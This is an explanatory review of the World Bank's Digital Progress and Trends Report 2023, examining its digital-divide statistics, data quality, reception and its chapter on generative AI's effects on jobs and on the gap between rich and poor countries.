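# The World Bank's Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023 and Its Treatment of Generative AI

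## What is the report, who made it and how was it received?

The *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023* is a World Bank book about how countries produce and use digital technology. The World Bank is an international development lender owned by its member governments, and it also publishes research on the countries it lends to. It released the report on 5 March 2024 as the first in a series. Most of the report covers internet use, the information technology industry and telecommunications networks. The fifth and last chapter covers artificial intelligence (AI), mainly generative AI, the kind of system that became famous when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

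### Contents and framework

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023* (2024) has five chapters in two parts, plus a data appendix. Part 1, "Progress", has three chapters, which cover adoption (who uses the internet, and which firms use digital tools), the digital sector (companies that make hardware, run networks and write software), and infrastructure such as broadband and data centres. Part 2, "Emerging Trends", has one chapter on digital public infrastructure (shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that other services build on) and one on AI. The AI chapter is 22 pages long, and the last five pages are notes and references.

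The report's two parts use different kinds of evidence. Part 1 draws mainly on data, including the authors' own new data set on output and employment in the digital sector, covering about 140 economies from 2000 to 2022. Chapter 5, on AI, is a literature review. One of its two figures comes from Stanford University's AI Index and the other from a working paper of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. The only evidence the Bank collected for the chapter was a survey of industry leaders. The appendix has country tables for adoption, the digital sector and infrastructure, but none for AI. The report's tables are therefore no particular reason to trust chapter 5, which is as reliable as the papers it cites.

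The *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023* organises its chapters around a framework adapted from the Bank's *World Development Report 2016*. The framework distinguishes production, which covers broadband, data centres, data platforms and digital-sector companies, from adoption by people, businesses and governments. New infrastructure and technology make wider use possible, which in turn influences where investors put their money. The report also pairs benefits with risks. For example, efficiency gains for large businesses may increase inequality, and innovation may leave a few firms in control of a market.

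The AI chapter has the same structure. It lists benefits, then risks, and then discusses whether AI will be a blessing or a curse for poorer countries. The chapter sorts these effects without weighing them, so it gives no estimate of whether the good will outweigh the bad and does not claim to.

### Income groups and generative AI

Nearly every international comparison in the report is between income groups. The Bank sorts economies by national income per person into low-, lower-middle-, upper-middle- and high-income groups, and revises the list every year. "Developing countries" means the first three groups, so the category includes both China, where 76 percent of people use the internet, according to the appendix tables, and Burundi, where 6 percent do. An average across such a mixed category may not describe any actual country well. The yearly revision causes a smaller problem, since a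 country can change groups between two dates on a chart. For one source, a global survey of how adults handle money, the report specifies that it uses the 2020 groups.

The Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023 defines generative AI as "a category of system that can create wholly novel content". Large language models are the type that handles text. Each is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple calculations whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. During training, the network predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The finished model writes by making such predictions one after another. According to the report, these models usually have hundreds of billions of parameters.

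The Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023 traces recent progress in generative AI to the transformer, which researchers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, proposed in 2017. For each word in a passage, a transformer calculates how relevant the other words are, a method called self-attention. Earlier designs processed text in order, but a transformer can process a whole passage in parallel, which made it practical to train on very large collections of text.

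The chapter uses these terms loosely. It says that large language models produce text, audio, images and video that nobody can tell from human work, but the 2020 paper it cites for this is about GPT-3, an OpenAI model that produced only text. The list of abbreviations gives LLM as "large language module". These errors are small but awkward in a book for policy makers who may have been new to the subject. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) defines generative AI more clearly, as AI that takes a request in ordinary language and draws on advances in large language models to produce text, images, audio, video or code.

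Chapter 5 describes generative AI and its capabilities as they stood in the middle of 2023. The latest exact date among its references is 16 August 2023, more than six months before the report's release. Some delay is normal for a book that goes through review and typesetting. The investment figures cover the first half of 2023, when generative AI companies raised US$14.1 billion in equity, including US$10 billion for OpenAI. The European Union's AI Act appears as a proposal. The authors expected the US Congress to pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which had already lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2023.

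### Authors, reviewers and money

Yan Liu, a senior economist at the Bank, led the team under the guidance of Christine Zhenwei Qiang, the director of its Digital Development Global Practice. All nine members of the core team, including Liu, worked in that department. Liu wrote the AI chapter with Hans Christian Boy, Saloni Khurana and Anshuman Sinha.

Three people from outside the Bank reviewed the report: Vivien Foster of Imperial College London, William Lehr of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anna M. Polomska-Risler, who worked on partnerships for the Broadband Commission, a United Nations body. Foster had been chief economist of the Bank's infrastructure vice-presidency. The reviewers inside the Bank were Mary Hallward-Driemeier, Timothy Kelly, Aart Kraay, Gaurav Nayyar and Davide Strusani.

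Two of the three outside reviewers came from infrastructure or broadband, so on paper the panel looks better suited to the chapters on networks than to the one on AI. For the 2025 edition, the World Bank chose an outside reviewer with a different background, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. A good part of the 2023 AI chapter's argument about rich and poor countries came from his 2021 paper with the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

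The Bank funded the report together with the Digital Development Partnership, a trust fund through which public and private partners support digital projects in low- and middle-income countries. Technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, also contributed to the AI chapter by responding to a survey of industry leaders. There is no sign that a funder or a respondent changed a finding. Still, the Bank finances digital projects and some of the companies it consulted sell digital products, so both stand to gain if governments spend more on digital infrastructure, as the report recommends among other things.

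In a notice at the front, the World Bank describes the report as the work of its staff with outside contributions. The findings do not necessarily reflect the views of the Bank, its Board of Executive Directors or the governments they represent, and the Bank does not guarantee that the data are accurate, complete or current. Chapter 5 is therefore not World Bank policy, though it is close to it in practice. Axel van Trotsenburg, then the Bank's senior managing director, signed the foreword and later used the report's figures in public.

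### Release, correction and sequel

Van Trotsenburg announced the report in a World Bank blog post, *The digital era for all*, a week before its release, which coincided with the Bank's first Global Digital Summit. The Bank has since corrected the text at least once. It lists a single change on the copyright page of the version marked "Revised 2024". A sentence in the executive summary now refers to people in low-income countries, one in four of whom used the internet in 2022. The Bank did not print the earlier wording, and the change does not affect the AI chapter.

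The authors planned an annual series, and in its press release the World Bank (2024) promised yearly updates that would serve as a "global benchmark". Within weeks, the plan had changed to a report every two years. Liu presented the findings on 17 May 2024 at an online seminar that the World Bank (2024) ran from its Tokyo office, and in its slides for the seminar the World Bank (2024) described the publication as "a new biennial report".

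The series had no 2024 edition. Its second edition, published in 2025, was again written by a team under Liu and Qiang and is about AI throughout. The fact sheet for it, the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), is dated 21 November 2025. Until the second edition came out, the series' only account of AI was from mid-2023, though the technology was changing fast.

### Reception

The World Bank said little about the AI chapter when it promoted the report. Its press release, *Accelerated by COVID and AI, Global Digital Landscape Remains Uneven* (2024), mentions AI in the headline, but the body is mostly about connection speeds, prices and jobs in information technology, with one sentence on AI near the end.

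Both the headline and the sentence go further than the research. The authors measured an acceleration in internet use and business software during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they have no measurement of AI speeding it up. The World Bank also wrote in the release that breakthroughs in AI "will accelerate growth as well as disruption", whereas the chapter's title includes the words "Huge Uncertainties". On its web page for the *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023*, the Bank highlighted three sets of findings, on growth in digital services, business use of technology and local app makers. AI appears there only as one of two trends to watch. In the Tokyo presentation, one of the 25 slides was about AI.

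Van Trotsenburg used the report in a speech at the summit the day after its release. He said Africa "cannot thrive" in the age of AI with 17 percent of the world's people and 2 percent of its data centre capacity, and warned that AI could widen the gap between countries (van Trotsenburg, 2024, *Remarks by Axel van Trotsenburg*). These points concern infrastructure and access, and neither the speech nor the earlier blog post includes the chapter's estimates of how many jobs AI could automate or its argument that AI could make cheap labour less valuable in trade.

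The speech was also less cautious than the foreword about cause and effect. In the foreword, van Trotsenburg wrote that researchers had linked 3G coverage to a 10 percent reduction in extreme poverty in Senegal. In the speech, this became a claim that faster internet "reduced" poverty there by that amount.

In the same speech, Van Trotsenburg said the Bank would create a vice presidency for digital work. He linked the decision to the general importance of digital trends and did not credit the report, so the timing is weak evidence that the report influenced it.

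Press coverage in March 2024 closely followed the Bank's press release. The News Agency of Nigeria based a story on it, which Realnews Magazine ran as *Global digital landscape remains uneven*, and Ashenews Daily published nearly the same text. Peoples Gazette, another Nigerian outlet, used the headline *One in four people can access internet in low-income countries*.

That headline repeats an error from the Bank's own press release, which gave the report's count of people who *use* the internet as the number who "are able to access" it. The difference is large, since the report puts mobile internet coverage in Africa at 84 percent of the population and use at 22 percent. A reader of the news story would conclude that three-quarters of people in the poorest countries have no internet coverage, when many of them have it but lack an affordable phone, the skills or a reason to go online.

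Other organisations passed the material on without judging it. Creamer Media, a publisher, offered the World Bank's abstract and a download on 6 March 2024. The trade site eTrade for all reposted the press release and the World Bank's chart feature, *Global Digitalization in 10 Charts*. The United Nations Economic Commission for Africa lists the report as a featured publication, and the UN Innovation Network has an entry that uses the World Bank's own words. The report's licence lets anyone copy it for free with attribution, so reposting it implies no opinion of the contents.

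The available counts show few scholarly citations of the report. IDEAS, a catalogue of economics research, lists five works citing the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023*, all from 2025. One covers the digital economy and urban–rural integration, and the others cover financial technology, motorway tolls, Latin American shipping, and AI in Latin American labour markets. Only the last, by Pablo Egana-delSol and Claudio Bravo-Ortega, has AI in its title. EconPapers, a related catalogue, showed three citations of the report in October 2025. Neither count shows how the citing authors used the report or whether they agreed with it, and both catalogues miss most work outside economics.

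A handful of web searches and one search of a preprint archive turned up no substantial independent review of the report. A single search for critics of the Bank's digital work found none who discussed it. These searches did not include newspaper archives or medical literature, so a fuller search might find something. The report could also be influential without being reviewed, since the Bank's lending staff and advisers can bring it to a finance ministry, and no citation index would record that.

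## How wide is the digital divide it measured, and how good are the measures?

No substantial outside review is available, so readers have to check the report's figures against its own tables and later data. Most of the connectivity figures come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, which collects numbers from governments and telephone companies and estimates the missing ones. These figures leave little doubt that the digital divide, the gap in access to technology, its quality or its use, is very wide. They are less reliable for measuring how the divide is changing, especially in the poorest countries.

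### Rich and poor countries in 2022

The internet-use figures in the table come from the report. The other rows are values behind the report's charts, taken from the World Bank's slides for its Tokyo seminar. The prices are medians, so prices are higher in half the countries in a group and lower in the other half.

| 2022 | High-income | Upper-middle-income | Lower-middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
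| People using the internet (%) | 92 | 79 | 56 | about 25 |
| Fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people | 37.8 | 30.7 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people | 144.8 | 104.2 | 66.4 | 27.6 |
| Price of a fixed plan (% of average monthly income) | 1.1 | 3.3 | 10.3 | 31.1 |
| Price of a mobile plan (% of average monthly income) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 9.4 |
| Price of the cheapest smartphone (% of average monthly income) | 4 | 14 | 28 | 61 |

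ITU counts people as internet users if they have been online in the past three months, from any place and on any device. The 25 percent therefore includes people who occasionally borrow a relative's phone. The number of subscriptions can differ from the number of users. Mobile subscriptions can exceed the population because many people have more than one, while a whole household or office may share a fixed line. The Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023 describes fixed broadband as reaching 38 percent of the population in rich countries, but the figure is 38 lines per 100 people, and those lines serve many more than 38 people.

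Mobile plans are less affordable in poor countries almost entirely because incomes are lower. Adjusted for local price levels, a mobile plan costs between US$12 and US$18 in all four income groups. Fixed plans also have higher prices in poor countries, at US$62 in the median low-income country compared with US$40 to US$47 in the other groups. Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023 describes this as 50 percent more than at other income levels. That is about right for the two richest groups, but the difference from lower-middle-income countries is closer to a third.

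The World Bank also estimates that even the cheapest smartphone costs 14 percent or more of a year's income for someone living on less than US$2 a day. On the Tokyo slides, the cheapest smartphone in a typical low-income country costs US$35. The two figures are consistent only if the US$2 is adjusted for local prices, as poverty lines usually are. At market exchange rates, US$2 a day is US$730 a year, and the phone would cost about 5 percent of that.

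Connections are also slower in poor countries. In 2023, median download speeds in high-income countries were ten times those in low-income countries on fixed lines and five times on mobile networks. Speeds in low-income countries had fallen slightly since 2019. The data come from Ookla, a company that runs an online speed test, so they cover only people who chose to take it. Some of the fall could come from new users with slow connections. The report's speed chart also wrongly gives the unit as megabytes per second, while the slides give megabits, which are one-eighth the size. This error doesn't affect the ratios between countries.

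The chapter's largest ratio between high-income and low-income countries is in data traffic. In 2022, the median high-income country had more than 20 times as much mobile data traffic per person as the median low-income country, and more than 1,700 times as much fixed-line traffic.

The fixed-line ratio mostly reflects how few lines low-income countries have. High-income countries had about 76 times as many fixed lines per person. The lines that exist in low-income countries are heavily used. Telecom Review, a trade publication, reported ITU averages for 2022 of 161 gigabytes a month per fixed line in low-income countries and 257 worldwide. In ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025), a line in a high-income country carries about twice as much traffic as one in a poorer country. Multiplying the differences in line numbers and traffic per line gives a ratio of roughly 150, far below 1,700.

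Much of the rest probably comes from comparing median countries. In the report's appendix, most low-income countries have fixed-line counts that round to zero per 100 people, while Syria has 7 and raises the group's average. The ratio of 1,700 fairly compares two typical countries, but it doesn't measure the difference between a connected household in Malawi and one in France.

The appendix lists monthly mobile traffic of 0.0 gigabytes per person in the United Kingdom, Greece and Israel, which must be missing data entered as zero. If the average for high-income countries includes those zeros, the true figure is higher than the reported 14 gigabytes.

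### Are poor countries falling further behind?

According to the executive summary, low-income countries "are falling further behind" in internet use. The heading in chapter 1 describes them only as continuing to lag. Whether they are falling further behind depends on the measure, the comparison countries, and whether the gap is calculated as a ratio or a difference.

Fixed-line traffic per person in low-income countries, for example, grew almost ninefold between 2019 and 2022. Suppose the median high-income country carried 700 gigabytes per person in 2019 and 1,000 in 2022. These two amounts are invented, but the ninefold growth and the 2022 ratio of 1,700 between the high-income and low-income medians are the report's. Traffic in the median low-income country would then have risen from about 0.07 gigabytes per person to about 0.6. The ratio would have fallen from over 10,000 to 1,700, so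 the low-income country would have been catching up fast in relative terms. But the difference would have grown from about 700 gigabytes to about 999, because the low-income country added only about half a gigabyte per person while the high-income country added 300.

The Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023 measures the gap as a difference and concludes that it widened. That is reasonable for judging whether people can use the same services, since a video call needs a certain amount of data however fast data use is growing. It is less useful for judging whether policy in poor countries is working. For that, ninefold growth in three years is relevant, even from a tiny base.

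For internet use, the claim is doubtful if the comparison is with high-income countries, where the share of people online rose from 87 percent in 2018 to 92 percent in 2022. The World Bank plotted a line for low-income countries without printing the 2018 figure, but a later release allows a rough estimate. ITU's *Global offline population steadily declines to 2.6 billion people in 2023* (2023) reports that the number of users in low-income countries grew by 44.1 percent between 2020 and 2023, when 27 percent of the population was online. Allowing for population growth, that implies about 20 percent were online in 2020, and presumably fewer in 2018.

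On those numbers, the difference between the richest and poorest groups was at least 67 percentage points in 2018 and about 67 in 2022. The ratio between them fell from at least 4.4 to about 3.7. So the gap did not grow on either measure and probably shrank a little.

The claim that the gap widened is much better supported when low-income countries are compared with middle-income ones. Internet use in lower-middle-income countries reached 56 percent in 2022. The report says this was a rise of "25 percent" since 2018, but it appears to mean percentage points, since India's growth alone would have lifted the average by more than a 25 percent rise allows. If so, 31 percent of people in these countries were online in 2018. Their lead over low-income countries was 31 points in 2022, and it must have been smaller in 2018 because some people in low-income countries were already online.

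Low-income countries have also fallen further behind every other income group in download speed and mobile broadband subscriptions since 2015. The executive summary would have been more accurate if it had said that more people in poor countries were getting online, but on slower connections than elsewhere, while middle-income countries moved ahead of them.

### Gaps within countries

The report has similar findings on place, age and sex. In low-income countries, the gap in internet use between urban and rural people grew from 22 to 25 percentage points between 2019 and 2022. The gap between people aged 15 to 24 and older people grew from 13 to 15 points, and the gap between men and women from 14 to 16. In upper-middle-income countries, the urban–rural gap fell from 29 points to 22. The report also says middle-income countries made progress on the gap between men and women, but its own chart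 shows that gap unchanged at 5 points in upper-middle-income countries and 15 in lower-middle-income ones.

The chapter's explanation is that most new users in low-income countries are "young males in urban areas". That may be true, but the chart shows each characteristic separately, so it cannot establish that most new users had all three.

A rise of two or three points is also small for data like these. Few governments pay for household surveys of internet use, and ITU estimates the missing figures with models based on factors such as subscriptions, prices and national income. If a country has only a national total, ITU estimates the urban share from comparable countries and works out the rural share from what is left. It does something similar for age and sex. The increases could be an artefact of this method, though the gaps themselves are too large to be.

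### Conflicting figures and the 2025 update

The figures for individual countries sometimes conflict. Chapter 1 reports that more than half of Indians were active internet users in 2022, citing newspaper stories, but the appendix puts the figure at 46 percent. The chapter also reports that use grew by 170 percent from one in five people in 2018, which would make it about 54 percent. The difference between 46 and 54 percent is roughly 110 million people, enough to move the average for all lower-middle-income countries by about three percentage points.

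The report's appendix lists 10 percent of Ugandans as internet users but 25 percent as mobile internet subscribers. People do not usually pay for mobile internet without using it, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong or out of date. The Republic of Congo has the same problem, with 9 percent using the internet and 23 percent subscribing.

These weaknesses affect how later figures should be read. ITU's 2025 figures put internet use at 94 percent in high-income countries and 23 percent in low-income countries. The World Bank's *Atlas of Global Development 2026* also puts use in low-income countries at less than a quarter of people. Taken at face value, these figures mean that use in the poorest countries has fallen since 2022 and that the gap with rich countries has grown from 67 to 71 percentage points.

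It almost certainly has not happened that way. The best check is the United Nations' list of least developed countries, which overlaps heavily with the low-income group but does not depend on the World Bank's yearly reclassification. ITU originally reported that 36 percent of people in those countries were online in 2022. Its first estimate for 2023 was 35 percent, and its estimate for 2025 is 34 percent. Yet ITU also estimated that internet use in these countries grew by 7.4 percent in 2025 alone. The share of people online cannot be falling while use grows that fast, so ITU must have lowered its estimates for the earlier years.

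Revisions of this size are normal. ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) raised the estimate of people online worldwide in 2024 from 5.5 billion to 5.8 billion.

Changes in the income groups could also play a part. Countries that grow richer leave the low-income group, and since they often have an above-average share of people online, their departure can lower the group's average. The clearest recent change, the removal of Ethiopia, would instead raise the average, because Ethiopia is a large country and only 17 percent of its people were online, according to the report's appendix. The World Bank left it unclassified for 2024 because it lacked recent income data, according to Our World in Data, a research site.

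Revision is therefore the main explanation, though measuring its exact share would require recalculating both years with the same list of countries. This means the report's most quoted figure, "one in four", was probably too high for 2022. The 71-point and 67-point gaps are not comparable because they come from different rounds of estimates.

Other measures changed little. By 2025, high-income countries had 39 fixed lines per 100 people and low-income countries had 0.6. Where fixed plans were available in low-income countries, they still cost more than a quarter of average income. Monthly mobile traffic per subscription was 17.9 gigabytes in high-income countries and 2.2 in low-income ones. 5G mobile networks covered 84 percent of people in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income ones.

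Worldwide, as in Africa, most people who are offline have a network nearby. According to the World Bank's *@ A Billion* page (2026), 2.2 billion people do not use the internet and 228 million live without any broadband signal, so only about a tenth of those offline could be offline for lack of coverage.

### Firms

Output in information technology services grew by 8 percent a year between 2000 and 2022, compared with 5.1 percent in the world economy, and employment grew by 6.7 percent a year, compared with 1.2 percent. China and the United States produce more than half of the world's output in both digital manufacturing and digital services.

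The report relies mainly on the Bank's Firm-level Adoption of Technology survey for data on firms that use the technology. The survey covers 18,622 firms in 14 countries, interviewed between 2019 and 2022. The Bank surveyed each country only once, so the data cannot show trends. Some comparisons between countries are also awkward because Senegal's interviews, for example, took place in 2019, before the pandemic, and Ghana's in 2021. Response rates ranged from 24 to 80 percent. The Bank adjusted the weights to reduce the resulting bias, but where about three-quarters of firms did not respond, the results depend heavily on that adjustment.

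Some of the country samples also cover only part of the country or its economy. The India sample covers two states, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh, and excludes agriculture. The Brazil sample covers only the state of Ceará, and the Bangladesh sample covers only manufacturing. Firms in Georgia answered online, which is hard to do without an internet connection, so it is unsurprising that nearly all of them had one.

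According to the report's abstract, fewer than half of firms in "many" developing countries are online. "Many" is a stretch, because the chart behind the claim shows this for only four of the 11 developing countries among the 14 countries surveyed. In those four, Ghana, Ethiopia, Burkina Faso and Senegal, all in sub-Saharan Africa, between 40 and 46 percent of firms are online. The figure for Bangladesh is 50 percent.

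The percentages are also predictions from a statistical model that adjusts for firms' age, size and sector. The adjustment makes comparisons between countries fairer, because a country with many small shops does not look less digitized merely for that reason. But the foreword presents the result as the actual share of firms that lack a connection, which is a different quantity.

The Ghanaian figures are hard to reconcile with one another. The authors report that more than half of firms there have a website, although fewer than half have an internet connection. About 40 percent use cloud computing (computing power and storage rented over the internet), which would be almost every firm that is online. Interviewers may have asked about websites and cloud computing only at firms with a computer or a connection. If so, both figures are too high as shares of all firms, and comparing them with figures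 from countries where nearly every firm is online is misleading.

The survey is more useful on the quality and depth of use. In Burkina Faso, more than 70 percent of firms had nothing faster than dial-up available to them. Firms in Bangladesh could expect their service to fail seven times a month. In Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana and Senegal, about one firm in five used online banking for payments, but almost none used it as their main method. A survey that asked only whether a firm used online banking would have missed most of that gap.

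The report's other source on firms is the Business Pulse Survey, which the Bank ran in dozens of countries between April 2020 and December 2022, mostly by telephone. The share of firms investing in digital tools rose from 16 percent in the first phase to 33 percent in the last. It rose from 10 to 20 percent among firms with fewer than five employees, and from 20 to 60 percent among those with more than 100. The number of sub-Saharan African countries surveyed fell from 13 in the first phase to three in the last, so part of the overall rise may come from a different mix of firms.

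Sales fell by between 10 and 16 percent at firms that invested, compared with between 23 and 29 percent at firms that did not. The comparison is among firms with similar scores for management and for digital practices before the pandemic, a sensible precaution because better-run firms might have coped well anyway.

The chart does not show that digital investment protected sales. Firms whose sales held up had more money to invest, so the effect could run the other way. Large firms invested far more often, and they usually have more savings and easier credit. The chart also pools all three phases, although digital investment was most common in the last one, when lockdowns were easing and sales were recovering for reasons unrelated to software. Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023 accurately calls the result an association, but on the Tokyo slides the World Bank put it under a causal heading,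 "Digital adoption improves firms' resilience in sales".

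## What did it say generative AI would do to work and to the gap between rich and poor countries?

The AI chapter reviews other researchers' studies and has no data of its own on how people use generative AI at work. Liu's team concluded from these studies that generative AI could replace few workers in poor countries, and that AI tools might help less skilled workers most. They also warned that AI could leave poor countries further behind.

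### How many jobs could AI take over?

The chapter's job estimates come from *Generative AI and Jobs* (2023), a working paper by Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and David Bescond for the International Labour Organization (ILO). They took an international list of occupations and the tasks in each. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score every task from 0 to 1 for how well generative AI could do it, so the scores are a language model's predictions, not measurements of AI doing the work.

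For each occupation, the researchers looked at the average score and how much the scores varied between tasks. In an invented example, a typist's tasks all score about 0.7, while a manager's range from 0.1 to 0.8. AI could do most of the typist's job, so typing has automation potential. Management has augmentation potential, because AI could help with parts of the job but the employer would still need a manager. Finally, the researchers counted how many people in each country work in each occupation.

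| Share of jobs, 2023 estimates (%) | Low-income | Lower-middle-income | Upper-middle-income | High-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation potential, men | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Automation potential, women | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| Augmentation potential, men | 10.3 | 13.4 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| Augmentation potential, women | 12.9 | 16.6 | 13.8 | 14.7 |

A secretary gets the same score in every country, so the differences in the table come entirely from the mix of jobs. Rich countries have more office work, and women do much of it. The chapter's chart leaves out a third class of occupations, which the ILO researchers called the "big unknown" because its scores fitted neither pattern.

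Liu's team also wrote that AI could automate more than half of clerical tasks. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond were more cautious, rating 24 percent of clerical tasks as highly exposed to AI and another 58 percent as moderately exposed.

The ILO rebuilt its index in 2025 using nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, a survey of 1,640 workers and expert judgement (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, *Disruption without Dividend*, 2026). The new index has four levels of exposure, which together cover 34 percent of jobs in high-income countries, 25 and 20 percent in the two middle-income groups, and 11 percent in low-income countries.

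Only the top level resembles the old automation class. In high-income countries, it contains 9.6 percent of women's jobs and 3.5 percent of men's, according to Empirical Economics of AI's *ILO Global AI Exposure Index*, an entry in a research catalogue. Those shares are close to the 2023 estimates. UN News (2025) reported that even these jobs are unlikely to disappear entirely, but that partial automation could leave clerical workers with fewer responsibilities, stagnant wages and less security.

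Liu's team warned that such estimates cannot predict what future AI will do and may be too low. Later results have supported that warning. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

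The index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver over the internet. The jump therefore matters much more to people who sell code or designs to clients abroad than to farmers and street traders, who are a large part of the workforce in low-income countries.

The Bank's estimates have also risen. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the press release for its *World Development Report 2026*, puts the share of jobs at risk of automation by generative AI at 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income countries. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that the figure for high-income countries is 14.2 percent. Both are higher than any comparable number in the 2023 chart, though a different method may explain some of the increase.

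For poor countries, scores that assume an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere also err in the other direction, overstating both the threat and the possible help from generative AI. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries to compare what people in the same occupation do. Workers in developing countries did much less of the non-routine analytical work that generative AI is best at.

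### Do the least skilled workers gain most?

The chapter's most encouraging evidence comes from three studies of people using AI tools. According to Liu's team, all three found that less skilled and less experienced workers benefited most. The first study supports this claim well and the second supports it partly, but it is doubtful that the third does.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied more than 5,000 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for an American software company. An AI tool suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the study could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it. Managers chose who got it first, which makes the study weaker than a randomised trial, but it also compared each agent's work before and after they got the tool.

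The chapter reports that agents using "ChatGPT tools" handled 14 percent more inquiries per hour. The developer actually built the tool on the older GPT-3, and most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT existed. The 14 percent also refers to problems solved per hour, a stricter measure than inquiries handled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 15 percent gain in the version they published in 2025.

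Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the less skilled agents solved 30 percent more problems per hour with the tool, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the tool did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. The developer had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training the tool, so it could pass on their habits.

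Liu's team offered this spread of good practice as the main explanation for all three results. That explanation does not fit the second study, Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails, and offered a random half ChatGPT for the second task. Access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent.

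Most participants who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, so the experiment is poor evidence that they had learned from better writers. Weak writers gained most in quality, but strong writers saved about as much time as weak ones. The tasks also required no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in ordinary work.

In the third study, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server. They randomly gave 45 of them access to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. Copilot users took 56 percent less time, but with so few people the true saving could be anywhere from 21 to 89 percent. Three of the four researchers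 worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, but a pattern that strong would appear in about one in 16 experiments even if experience made no difference. Education and income had no clear effect on the gain.

The chapter also overlooks that two of the three studies were largely about workers in developing countries, which may be the most relevant fact for its readers. Most of the programmers came from India and Pakistan, and 89 percent of the call-centre agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. These two studies show that such workers can use AI well, at least when they already have a computer, a good connection and foreign customers.

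Later trials found smaller or more mixed effects. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at three companies with 4,867 programmers. Those with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. If AI had cut the time for all their work by 56 percent, they would have completed more than twice as many tasks as those without it.

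*Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that an AI assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba shortened customer-service chats and raised ratings. But customers were just as likely to come back for help within three days, which suggests the agents were not solving more problems. The tool also disrupted the work of the best agents.

A trial in Kenya contradicts the idea that the weakest always gain most. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) gave some small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp and others an ordinary business guide. On average, the AI made no difference to business results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the paper, while those who were struggling did 8 to 10 percent worse. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems.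 Business owners also have to judge whether the advice is any good, whereas a call-centre agent needs a good reply to a common question.

### Wages, profits and jobs

Even if AI makes workers in one occupation more equal, inequality in the whole economy can grow. The chapter cites research suggesting that the gains from new technology often go to highly skilled workers and to the owners of capital, meaning machines, software and companies. For example, Yang (2022) found that AI innovation at electronics companies in Taiwan was associated with a smaller share of less-educated staff. This research and the three experiments do not refute each other, because most of the research concerns older kinds of AI or automation in general, and the experiments measured output, not pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total hiring, and noted that a company could respond by hiring more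 novices or replacing them.

Evidence on jobs has begun to appear since the report's publication. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13 percent relative to less exposed workers. An August 2026 update by the same researchers put the gap at 19 percent but found no widespread displacement. Another study found that job postings for writing, coding and similar tasks fell by 21 percent relative to those for manual-intensive work after ChatGPT's release.

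The second result suggests that clients could need fewer freelancers like the Indian and Pakistani programmers in the Copilot experiment, even if a tool makes each of them faster. But neither study covers the farms, shops and workshops where most people in poor countries work, so the wider effect on jobs there is unknown.

### Two routes to a wider gap

The chapter gives two ways in which AI could widen the income gap between countries. First, a few AI developers in a few countries could come to dominate the market and collect profits from the whole world, an argument close to one made by Korinek and Stiglitz. Second, rich countries would adopt AI faster because their wages are higher. A robot that costs US$5,000 a year saves money for an employer paying a worker US$30,000, but not for one paying US$2,000. As robots improve, the countries that use more of them pull further ahead.

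Cristian Alonso and colleagues (2020) worked out the second part of this argument in a mathematical model for the International Monetary Fund. The model has two countries that differ only in overall productivity, and robots are close substitutes for workers. Better robots raise the return on investment most in the rich country. If money can move freely between countries, it leaves the poor one, and output there falls for a time.

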